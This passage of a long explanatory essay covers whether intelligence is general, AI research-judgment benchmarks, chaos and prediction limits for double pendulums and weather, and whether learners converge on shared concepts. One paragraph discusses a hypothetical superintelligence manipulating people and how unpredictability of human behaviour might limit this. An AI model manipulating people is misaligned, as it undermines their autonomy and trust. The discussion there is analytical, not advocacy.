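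There is also some evidence on how round the ball is. Chollet designed a series of tests, called ARC, to measure how efficiently people and machines learn. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games. People could solve every game, but when the test came out, all the leading AI models scored below 1%, as R&D World reports. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation that runs the test gives a later model's score as 99.9%. Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. (It got this score with OpenAI's own software for preserving its reasoning between moves. When it could carry forward only its own notes, it scored 62.7%.)

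These games can be finished in half the moves typical people take, so in this respect there was room for more than a marginal improvement. But Astra had learned from an enormous amount of data before it saw the first game, and Chollet's definition takes earlier experience into account. A child learns to talk from far fewer words than any such model reads. People may therefore still learn more efficiently over a lifetime, even though they now play these games less efficiently.

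### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet also appealed to a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, to argue that no intelligence is general. David Wolpert, who later asked what we cannot even imagine, published it with William Macready in 1997. It is about searching. A searcher examines options one at a time, learns the value of each, and can use the results so far to choose the next. Wolpert and Macready proved that if every possible assignment of values to options is equally likely, all methods that never examine the same option twice do equally well on average. In symbols, for any two methods A and B and any number of steps m,

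Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B),

where each sum runs over every possible assignment f, and P is the probability that the method finds a particular sequence of values d in its first m steps.

An example with three boxes shows how this works. Each box either contains a coin (1) or is empty (0), so there are eight possible arrangements. The searcher may open two boxes. Method A opens the left box and then the middle one. Method B also opens the left box first, then opens the middle box if the left one has a coin, or the right box if it is empty.

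| Left, middle, right | Coins found by A | Coins found by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

B does better when the only coin is on the right and worse when it is in the middle, so the two methods find the same total number of coins. B's extra care doesn't help because the searcher learns nothing about the other boxes from opening one. Of the four arrangements with an empty left box, two have a coin in the middle and two have a coin on the right. Any other method would also find eight coins, even one designed to avoid them.

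Across all possible problems, then, a genius does no better than someone who picks at random. But the problems in our world don't seem to be an even mix of all possible ones. Suppose there are always exactly two coins, in neighbouring boxes, so that only 1 1 0 and 0 1 1 are possible. A searcher who opens the middle box first always finds a coin on the first try, while one who starts on the left does so only half the time. In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a commenter says that the theorem matters only where all data are equally likely, and that our universe doesn't seem to be like that.

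A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots can take 2^10,000 forms, and nearly all of them look like television static rather than a face or a tree. An eye that works well for faces and trees but badly for static has almost no disadvantage in practice, though it is no better than any other eye across all possible pictures.

The theorem applies to people and worms as much as to machines, so if it showed that no machine could be generally more intelligent than a person, it would also show that no person is generally more intelligent than a worm.

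Still, a method succeeds because it suits the problems it is used on. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue for specialised machines. They add that if you spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This is true if every task needs its own share, but a pocket calculator uses one procedure for addition rather than a separate circuit for every sum. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, and can hurt when they compete. Researchers have to find out by experiment which happens.

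Towell goes further and says the theorem guarantees that our minds are poor at problems evolution never tested. The theorem guarantees this only on average, across all possible problems. New problems may share regularities with old ones, and humans have solved problems their ancestors never faced, such as landing on the moon.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI quarrelled in public about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave chess as an example, saying "We suck" at it because we have too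 little memory and search through possible moves too slowly.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he wrote that, in theory, a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers the human brain and large AI models to be approximately such systems. He found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, and did not see the game as evidence against his view.

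LeCun gives a longer answer in a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess compared with the best programs, and that we think he is only because other people are worse. They also argue that even if brains could compute anything in principle, our finite time, memory and attention let us handle only an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems.

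Both sides are right about chess. You could carry out every step of a chess program with pencil and paper, so in Hassabis's sense you can use its method. But if the program examines a million positions a second and you manage one a minute, you would need almost two years of nonstop work to match one second of the program's. Kelly's third objection relied on the same difference between what a mind can do in principle and what it can do in the time available.

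The infinitesimal fraction is less troubling. There are 2^1,024 ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, but nearly all of them have no pattern, like the pictures of static, and nobody needs to learn them. The useful things we do badly or not at all, such as predicting the shape of a protein or finding our way by echoes, are better evidence that we are specialised.

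Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast the system learns. However, they don't define which tasks are useful. One system may also learn languages quickly and motor skills slowly while another does the reverse, so a single score would still need to weight the tasks. A machine that met their definition would be what many people mean by a superintelligence. Much of their disagreement with Hassabis therefore seems to be about the word "general" rather than how capable machines can become.

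### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), makes the most thorough recent case against a single scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They argue that any single score would depend on an arbitrary list of tasks and weights, much as a Legg–Hutter score depends on the reference machine. They also point out that if minds can't be put in a single order, whatever grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion can't be intelligence.

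They also object to using people as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they do poorly at human tasks such as spelling, and people would achieve very little in the deep sea or in interstellar space. The human standard has also changed over time. Chess seemed a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, gave a recent example in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models artificial general intelligence, but that they still lack the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs.

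Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier may recognise objects reliably and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people cannot see, so at least some of these errors are systematic, although critics have treated them as proof that the program understands nothing. People fall for optical illusions too, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. On this view, we cannot judge a system's general intelligence from one absurd mistake or a brilliant result on an IQ test.

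The usual defence of the word "intelligence" is that abilities tend to rise together, as the blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2025. Psychologists have known since the early twentieth century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If this is true of mental abilities in general, we can call one mind more intelligent than another without deciding how much weight to give each ability, as long as the gap is as large as the one between Carlsmith's mansion and shack.

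The strength of this defence depends on how closely the abilities are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that the weaker the correlations, the more information a single number loses, and they think the correlations people show on IQ tests may not hold for other kinds of mind. A correlation found in one population may not hold in another. Tall people tend to have large feet, for example, but we could not use that to estimate another animal's height from its feet. Successive language models have also tended to improve at many tasks at once, probably because developers train them in similar ways with more data and computing power each time. One number may therefore summarise the differences between these models quite well but still be a poor guide to how any of them compares with a person.

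### Models that design experiments well and judge proposals badly

Research on AI has produced some examples of uneven ability. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were very confident. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

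The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at practical tasks, scored close to the 50% expected by chance. Almost every model scored close enough to 50% for chance to explain the result.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points. Random guessing would match or beat Fable 5's score about one time in 25, so the test provides little evidence about which model is best. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. If these are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

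A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also brought up web search and doubted that either side had enough resources to give a considered opinion. More time and information might raise the models' scores, but it is still striking that models that write excellent software scored barely above chance.

Models do much better when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate program wrote the code so that coding skill would not affect the result. Compared with the best attempt by a human expert on each problem, the best model, Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient, meaning that it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above the human level.

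Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they report that the newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but their research questions were mostly no better. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models read the research literature up to 2025 and propose new projects, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with research published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions of that research, but the approaches they proposed were far from the ones researchers took.

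Some of this unevenness may come from the tests. TasteVal measures results, while TASTE and IdeaTaste measure agreement with human researchers. A proposal better than anything researchers had thought of would score poorly on IdeaTaste, because nobody would have published anything like it. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, such a test partly measures how familiar an intelligence is. Still, when experienced researchers are confident that one proposal is much better than another, they are probably often right, so models that fail to distinguish the two probably lack something.

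### Growth without a single scale

If there is no single scale, the claim that intelligence will grow without limit has no exact meaning until somebody says which abilities count and how much each counts. Each ability can still grow, with or without a ceiling. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, for example, requires only that skill at designing machines keep rising.

That skill is itself a combination of skills, however, and a weak one can slow down the whole. For example, choosing what to investigate might take 20% of the time in a research project and still have to be done by people. If machines did the other 80% a hundred times faster, the project would go less than five times faster, and even if they did it instantly, it would go only five times faster. An intelligence explosion could therefore be considerably slower for as long as machines are poor at judging which questions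 to pursue.

Even the growth of a single ability is difficult to measure. In Sherburn's test, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores on the same problems give a doubling time of about fifteen months. These two rates would lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

"Smarter than humans" has no precise meaning when a machine is better at some tasks and worse at others. But the phrase is clear if the machine is better at every task on a particular list, because then it doesn't matter how the tasks are weighted. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can come first in every environment a computer could simulate, but people care about far fewer tasks. We would write the list to suit human purposes, and that is the right list for judging how machines could help or harm us.

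Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines work differently from brains. They may be right, but how reassuring this is depends on what the advantages are, because an advantage can give its holder little control. Humans decide what happens to forests, for example, even though squirrels are better at remembering where they put their acorns.

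## What the double pendulum shows about prediction and description, 2022–2026

Prediction matters to people, and for some simple devices, such as the double pendulum, we can measure in seconds how far ahead our predictions hold. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. If you lift it and let go, the lower arm swings, spins over the top and reverses in a way that looks random, although the device has only two moving parts. It has led to two arguments, one about whether different minds must describe the same thing in the same way, and one about whether more intelligence always brings longer forecasts.

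### Counting variables from video

To forecast the motion, you need four numbers at the start: the angle of each arm and how fast each angle is changing. Physicists call these the state variables because together they specify the system's condition at one moment. A photograph shows the angles but not the speeds, so it can't show whether the lower arm is about to swing left or right.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, asked whether a program could find the number of state variables from video alone. Each frame of their videos contained 49,152 numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, nearly all of them redundant. They trained a neural network to predict the next two frames from two consecutive ones. The network had to compress the input frames into a much shorter list of numbers, so that list had to contain the information needed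 to predict the motion.

The list was still longer than necessary. To find out how many of its numbers were independent, Chen and colleagues treated each list as a point in a space with many dimensions and counted its neighbours. If the points lie along a line, doubling the search distance around a point gives about twice as many neighbours. On a surface it gives about four times as many, and in four dimensions about sixteen times as many. For the double pendulum, the estimate was 4.7 dimensions. Hod Lipson, who directs the laboratory at Columbia University, "thought this answer was close enough", according to Columbia Engineering (2022).

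A second network then compressed the list into four numbers. Forecasts that passed through these four numbers at every step stayed recognisable for longer than forecasts that used 64 or 8,192 numbers, which soon blurred. Chen and colleagues also tried systems whose state variables nobody knows. The program returned 8 variables for a lava lamp and 24 for the flames in a fireplace.

The science writer Tom Hartsfield pointed out in Big Think that the program's unrounded estimates were 4.71 for the ordinary double pendulum and 5.34 for a version with a spring. The correct answers are 4 and 6, so neither estimate rounds to the right number, and an average physics undergraduate would do better. He argued that if the program fails on easy problems, we have no reason to believe its estimates of 7.89 for the lava lamp and 24.70 for the fire.

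Chen and colleagues had rounded to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and speeds come in pairs. This turns 4.71 into 4 and 5.34 into 6, but it relies on physics that the method was meant to do without. The rule also doesn't hold for every system, since *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) gives the flow behind a cylinder a dimension of 3.

Hartsfield was right about the estimates, but later methods have improved on them. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports estimates of 4.02 for the double pendulum and 6.00 for the elastic one. Its rerun of the earlier method gave 3.52 and 4.46, so that method could overestimate or underestimate. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) recovered the correct numbers for the single and double pendulum from as few as a hundred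 samples.

His doubt about the fire still stands. Gulati and colleagues add that the number of variables depends on what you want to predict, because forecasting where an object will go takes different information from recording its shape. The figure of 24 may therefore be the number of variables needed to predict the next frames of one video clip, rather than a property of fire.

### Different variables on each restart

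Columbia titled its announcement "Columbia Engineering Roboticists Discover Alternative Physics". Each time the researchers restarted the program, it produced the same number of variables, but the variables themselves differed. In one set of four, two roughly matched the angles of the arms. The other two matched nothing the researchers tried, including speeds and energies. Lipson had long wondered whether intelligent aliens would have found the same laws we have, and Columbia Engineering concluded that there are alternative ways to describe the universe.

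Different descriptions of the same system exist, but they may differ less than they seem to. If you redraw the grid on a town map so that its lines run north-east and north-west, neither new coordinate alone tells you how far east a house is, and neither would match "east" perfectly if you compared them one at a time. But the houses are still in the same places, two coordinates still locate each one, and you can calculate the old coordinates from the new ones.

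The same is true of state variables. Let x stand for the familiar variables, F for the rule that turns the state at one moment into the state at the next, and φ for a translation into new variables, so that y = φ(x). If you can reverse the translation, the new variables follow the rule

G(y) = φ(F(φ⁻¹(y))).

To use G, you translate y back into the familiar variables, move them forward one step, and translate the result into the new variables. G's forecasts match F's exactly. The formula for G may look ugly, but it is the same physics in another notation, like Newton's and Lagrange's versions of mechanics.

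Some choices of variables do not allow a reverse translation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the kinetic and potential energy of a single pendulum could replace its angle and speed. But a pendulum has the same two energies whether it is rising or falling through a given height. A moment later, the rising pendulum is higher than the falling one and its energies are different, so knowing only the current energies is not enough to predict even the later energies.

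A reversible translation keeps the number of variables the same if it is smooth enough that nearby states stay close together. Without this condition, you could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits. The pair 0.19 and 0.34 would become 0.1394, and you could always recover the original pair. But the nearby pair 0.20 and 0.34 would become 0.2304, so a small change in the pendulum could produce a large jump in the variable.

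The variables from the Columbia study did not fully meet this condition. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* shows them jumping abruptly within one video, and *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* calls their arrangement highly disorganised. Both studies obtained more orderly variables by adding constraints during training. *Physics from Video* (2026) states exactly when a variable learned from video is a smooth re-description of the true one, but says this is hard to verify from the pixels alone.

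Even so, the program's four variables contained much of the familiar information. Chen and colleagues trained another small network to calculate the arms' angles and speeds from them. Its typical error was about 10 degrees for the angles, and its errors for the speeds were 88 and 127 degrees per second, so the conversion was rough. Since the program could produce the next frames from its variables, they must have contained some information about the speeds, mixed together in a way that comparing one variable at a time would not reveal.

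A network trained with a different method can find almost the textbook variables. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) used simulated videos of a single pendulum. They trained a network to keep only the information in past frames that helps predict future ones, without giving it angles or speeds. When they plotted its two variables against each other, the points formed a ring. Position around the ring corresponded to the pendulum's angle, and distance from the centre to its speed. Apart from a rotation and a mirror reflection, this is a standard way to draw a pendulum's possible states. The result suggests that the Columbia variables were strange largely because of the method, though a single pendulum is an easy case and Martini and colleagues had built in the assumption that the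 state changes only a little between frames.

Two descriptions that agree about one pendulum may not work equally well for others. A physicist who lengthens an arm can predict the new pendulum's motion by changing one number in the equations, while someone with only the network's variables would probably have to film it and train the network again. The experiment shows that we have a great deal of freedom in how we describe a pendulum, but it does not show that there is a rival physics, because the program produced no law that anyone could test elsewhere, let alone one that contradicts Newton's. The experiment also provides no example of a harder case, in which theories make the same predictions but disagree about what exists.

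### How far ahead anyone can see

A smooth change of variables also leaves unchanged how quickly small errors grow. If you start two double pendulums almost alike, they soon move quite differently. A system is chaotic when tiny differences grow exponentially in this way. A difference d at the start becomes roughly

d · e^(λt)

after a time t, where λ is the rate of growth. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance. The time this takes is the prediction horizon,

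T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / d).

Describing the pendulum with different variables can make an error look two or ten times larger, but it can't change how often the error doubles. Aliens who used their own variables would therefore see their prediction errors grow at about the same rate as ours.

In August 2026, the pseudonymous blogger chaotropy estimated in *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling* how far ahead the motion of a real double pendulum can be predicted. Researchers at IBM had filmed 21 runs of the pendulum with a high-speed camera and published the positions of markers on its arms. The blogger fitted the standard equations of motion to 16 of the runs, trained a small neural network on the same 16, and used each to forecast the other five from a measured starting state. For a third comparison, the blogger ran the equations twice, from starting states that differed by about as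 much as the camera's measurement error.

| Comparison | Time before the paths separate |
|---|---|
| Fitted equations and the film | 0.91 seconds |
| Small network and the film | 0.50 seconds |
| Two runs of the equations, with starts the camera could not tell apart | 1.40 seconds |
| The same, with a camera ten times as precise | about 2.5 seconds |
| The same, with a camera a hundred times as precise | about 3.5 seconds |

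Paths count as separate here when they are more than a tenth of the total arm length apart. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026), which evidently uses the same films, gives the arm lengths as 91 and 70 millimetres, so the threshold is about 16 millimetres.

If ten times the precision adds about one second, λ is about 2.3 per second, and errors double roughly every 0.3 seconds. A 1-millimetre error grows to 16 millimetres after four doublings, or about 1.2 seconds. If the same rate held at every scale, knowing the starting position to within the width of an atom would extend the forecast to about eight seconds. A one-minute forecast would require accuracy to about 10⁻⁵⁹ millimetres.

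The gap between 0.91 and 1.40 seconds comes from imperfect equations, since real arms bend, bearings rub and the table shakes. Chaotropy argues that even a much smarter forecaster working from this camera's data could gain at most that half second. This limit is probably too strict, because the film also contains frames from before the starting moment, which a clever forecaster could combine to work out the starting state more precisely. Averaging a hundred independent measurements reduces random error tenfold, which would extend the forecast by about another second, though in practice the gain would be smaller because chaos magnifies the errors in older frames too. Intelligence can therefore partly substitute for a better camera, but each further second of prediction still requires about ten times the precision.

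This is one person's analysis, and the network was deliberately small, so it is weak evidence of how well machine learning could do. Other researchers believe the camera took 500 frames per second rather than the published 400, which would shorten all the times by a fifth. These caveats don't affect the main conclusion, that how far ahead the motion can be predicted grows only logarithmically with precision, because errors grow exponentially.

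### "Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience"

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue that some abilities have limits. Writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, they imagine a machine with unlimited thinking power that must still obey the laws of physics. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that a vast enough intelligence could calculate the whole future from the forces and positions of everything at one instant. Heninger and Johnson answer that even if exact knowledge of the present were enough to calculate the future, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system would allow approximate predictions only for a limited time.

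According to the formula for the horizon, better measurements would keep extending the forecast without limit. Physics sets a limit because d cannot shrink to zero. Molecules jostle one another, and quantum mechanics does not allow anything to have an exact position and an exact speed at the same time. Heninger and Johnson write that atomic-scale uncertainty can make visible motion unpredictable surprisingly soon, and the pendulum's eight seconds fit that description.

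This is a good argument, and more precise than most claims about the limits of intelligence. It identifies a limit on prediction that no amount of thinking can overcome, and for some systems we can estimate that limit. But it applies only to particular questions. A real double pendulum gradually loses energy to friction, so anyone can predict that it will be hanging straight down tomorrow. Heninger and Johnson accept that in simple chaotic systems the statistics often remain predictable when the details don't. For example, we can safely predict that Paris will be warmer in July than in January three years from now, even though nobody can forecast its temperature on a particular day. They add that in more complicated systems even the statistics may change unpredictably.

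Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. If chaos in the brain makes some of our behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate us. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but they say that nobody yet knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. Unpredictability also may not protect us much. A good salesman can't predict what a customer will say in ten minutes, but he doesn't need to, because he can listen to each answer before choosing his next remark.

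### Control by feedback

Machines can use the same method. If errors double every 0.3 seconds and a motor corrects the pendulum every hundredth of a second, an error grows by only about 2% between corrections. Engineers balance double pendulums upside down on moving carts this way, although they could not predict the motion of a free double pendulum for more than a few seconds. Chaos can also make a system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects. In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed pushes can hold a chaotic system to a regular motion.

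Chaotropy gives the example of a hunting dragonfly, whose predictions have to hold for only a fraction of a second. The dragonfly catches its prey in 200 to 500 milliseconds, succeeds about 95% of the time, and starts to correct its course 30 to 70 milliseconds after the prey turns.

Feedback works only for someone who can observe the system and act on it in time. It does not help with a hurricane, which nobody can steer, or with decisions that nobody can reverse, such as releasing a new species into a river. Where feedback does work, limits on forecasting restrict control much less than they restrict prediction, and most hopes and fears about superintelligence depend more on control.

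The blogger concludes that machines that only reason, however fast, can't replace measurements nobody has made. Developing the Saturn V rocket's main engine took about 3,200 full-scale tests, and engineers judged each new layout of its fuel injector plate by firing the engine. But this limit applies to machines without instruments, and people can supply those. The blog also describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, using the results of each batch to choose the next, and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as its starting point.

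Designers can also avoid chaos. Clockmakers, for example, used a single pendulum rather than a double one. An intelligent planner who can't predict the result of one method may be able to choose another that is predictable.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-known chaotic system, and meteorologists have long put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. The figure goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), who recount this history in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, think the limit may be too low.

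The modern case for a limit on prediction comes from the atmosphere, and it is stronger than the case from the pendulum. In the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, because a thunderstorm changes more quickly than a weather system the size of a continent. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If these gains shrink quickly enough, forecasts cannot reach beyond a fixed time, however good the instruments become. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) concludes that no model, whatever its design or training, can make skilful day-to-day forecasts once the uncertainty about the starting conditions has grown as large as the normal variation in the weather.

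Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting network trained on past weather records. For 732 starting times in 2020, they looked up the weather that followed and adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast matched it as well as possible. This reduced the error after ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases that they adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some measurable skill for 33. They argue that if small errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting state should have produced a useful forecast for so long.

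Finding the right starting state required knowing the weather that came later, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Nobody has a way to find that state in advance. GraphCast is chaotic too, and small errors in it double about once a day, so they grow about a billionfold in thirty days. Vonich and Hakim needed extra decimal places in their calculations to adjust the longest forecasts, and no network of weather stations could measure the air that finely.

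The adjusted starting states may also have made up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim started Pangu-Weather, a network with a different design, from the same states, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, separately for each of 36 dates. Over ten days, this reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. So a good match with the later weather doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

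Vonich and Hakim next accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both networks. The adjusted starting states alone then reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. Much of the original gain seems to have been specific to GraphCast. They now say that possible overfitting "raises uncertainty" about treating the thirty-day result as evidence of a longer limit for the real atmosphere. The limit may well lie beyond two weeks, but this work does not establish that.

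Networks like these are also doubtful evidence about the limit because they lack the mechanism that is supposed to cause it. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four recent AI weather models and found that they poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps is skilful for 9.3 days and shows no butterfly effect. The version that uses one-hour steps shows something like a butterfly effect, but its skill lasts only 2.0 days.

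Some of that loss could come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simplified mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast those variables about seven times as accurately as networks trained on the full data.

Nobody can recover the fast variables from the slow ones, so leaving them out is not a change of coordinates. The choice of description can therefore affect a forecast if the description omits something. A forecaster who ignores individual thunderstorms may predict next week's air pressure better than one who tries to follow them all, so a more intelligent forecaster might predict further ahead with the same instruments by choosing better what to ignore. Omissions may also make some forecasts worse. AI weather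 models do poorly on extremes that have no precedent in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing small-scale physics is part of the reason.

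## Whether separate learners arrive at the same concepts, 1962–2026

Two forecasters who describe the weather with different variables may disagree at first. In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under one condition, such disagreements shrink as both forecasters see more of the same data. Their theorem covers only forecasts, and learners who make the same forecasts may still have different concepts.

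### Forecasts that merge

The theorem is about Bayesian learners, who start with a probability for every possible course of events and update it by the rules of probability. Suppose Ann and Ben watch the same coin. Ann starts out thinking that every bias is equally likely, while Ben starts as if he had already seen eight heads in a row. After n tosses with h heads, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are

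Ann: (h + 1)/(n + 2)  Ben: (h + 9)/(n + 10).

Before the first coin toss, Ann estimates the chance of heads at 50% and Ben estimates it at 90%. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, their estimates are 50% and 54%. After 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, their estimates differ by 0.04 percentage points.

Blackwell and Dubins extended this to any process and to the whole future, not only the next toss. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, states the condition. If P stands for Ann's probabilities and Q for Ben's, every event to which P gives probability zero must also have probability zero under Q. Then, as the shared data accumulate, the largest gap

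|P(A | data) − Q(A | data)|

over all future events A shrinks to zero, with probability 1 by Ben's reckoning. If the condition also holds with P and Q swapped, Ann can be equally sure of it. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums the theorem up in a line: rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree, given enough common data.

Being too opinionated is easier than it sounds. Carl is certain that a coin is exactly fair. Ann spreads her belief over infinitely many possible biases, so she gives exact fairness a probability of zero, and the condition fails. If she sets aside even 1% for an exactly fair coin, the condition holds in one direction, and she will eventually agree with Carl if he is right. But if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, Ann's forecast approaches 70% while Carl's stays at 50% forever, even though both watch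 the same tosses. Fodor's bounded minds, which cannot consider a hypothesis they have no concepts for, may be in Carl's position without knowing it.

By the invariance theorem, ideal reasoners who measure simplicity with different programming languages meet the condition, so their forecasts merge even if they give most weight to different programs, as with the falling apple. Similarly, Ben could forecast tosses well by keeping a tally of heads, without forming the concept of a bias.

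### When a concept is certain to translate

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what would guarantee that one learner's concept can be expressed in another's terms. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is one that nobody observes directly, such as a temperature known only from thermometer readings.

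Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at some whole number of degrees. Two people each take 100 readings with cheap thermometers that are typically off by 1 degree, in either direction. Alice explains both batches of readings by the room's temperature, T, which meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once you know T, the first batch tells you nothing more about the second, because the errors of the two thermometers are unrelated. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | T) = P(X₁ | T) · P(X₂ | T), where X₁ and X₂ are the two batches.
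- **Redundancy.** Either batch alone is enough to work out T. The average of 100 readings is typically off by only a tenth of a degree, so rounding it gives the wrong answer less than once in a million times.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that if Bob's variable meets the first condition, it determines T, whatever else it contains. T can be calculated from either batch, so the two batches have T in common, and Bob's variable has to account for everything they have in common. He might think in Fahrenheit, or in terms of the energy of air molecules, but anyone who knew the value of his variable could calculate Alice's. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, it can be calculated from Alice's too.

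They also prove the converse, that no other variable has this guarantee. Bob could use the first batch of readings itself as his explanation, because once he knows it, he can learn nothing more about it from the second. Alice's concept is then guaranteed to follow from his only if the first batch determines it. Bob could equally use the second batch, so that must determine her concept too. If her concept were "the temperature and the colour of the wallpaper", it would explain the link between the batches just as well, but Bob can't learn the wallpaper's colour from the readings, so his concept need not include it.

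Few real cases fit the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell show that small departures from them weaken the result only slightly. In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. On average, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

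This partly answers Davidson and Quine. Two minds that make identical predictions may use different concepts, but some of those concepts must be translatable. This guarantee requires that Alice and Bob already divide the world into the same two parts, and that each fully explain the link between those parts. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also proves only that a translation exists, which may not help anyone find it.

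Wentworth and Lorell suggest that minds with limited memory will tend to use natural latents, because these carry the least information needed to link the observations. Researchers can test this guess on trained networks.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

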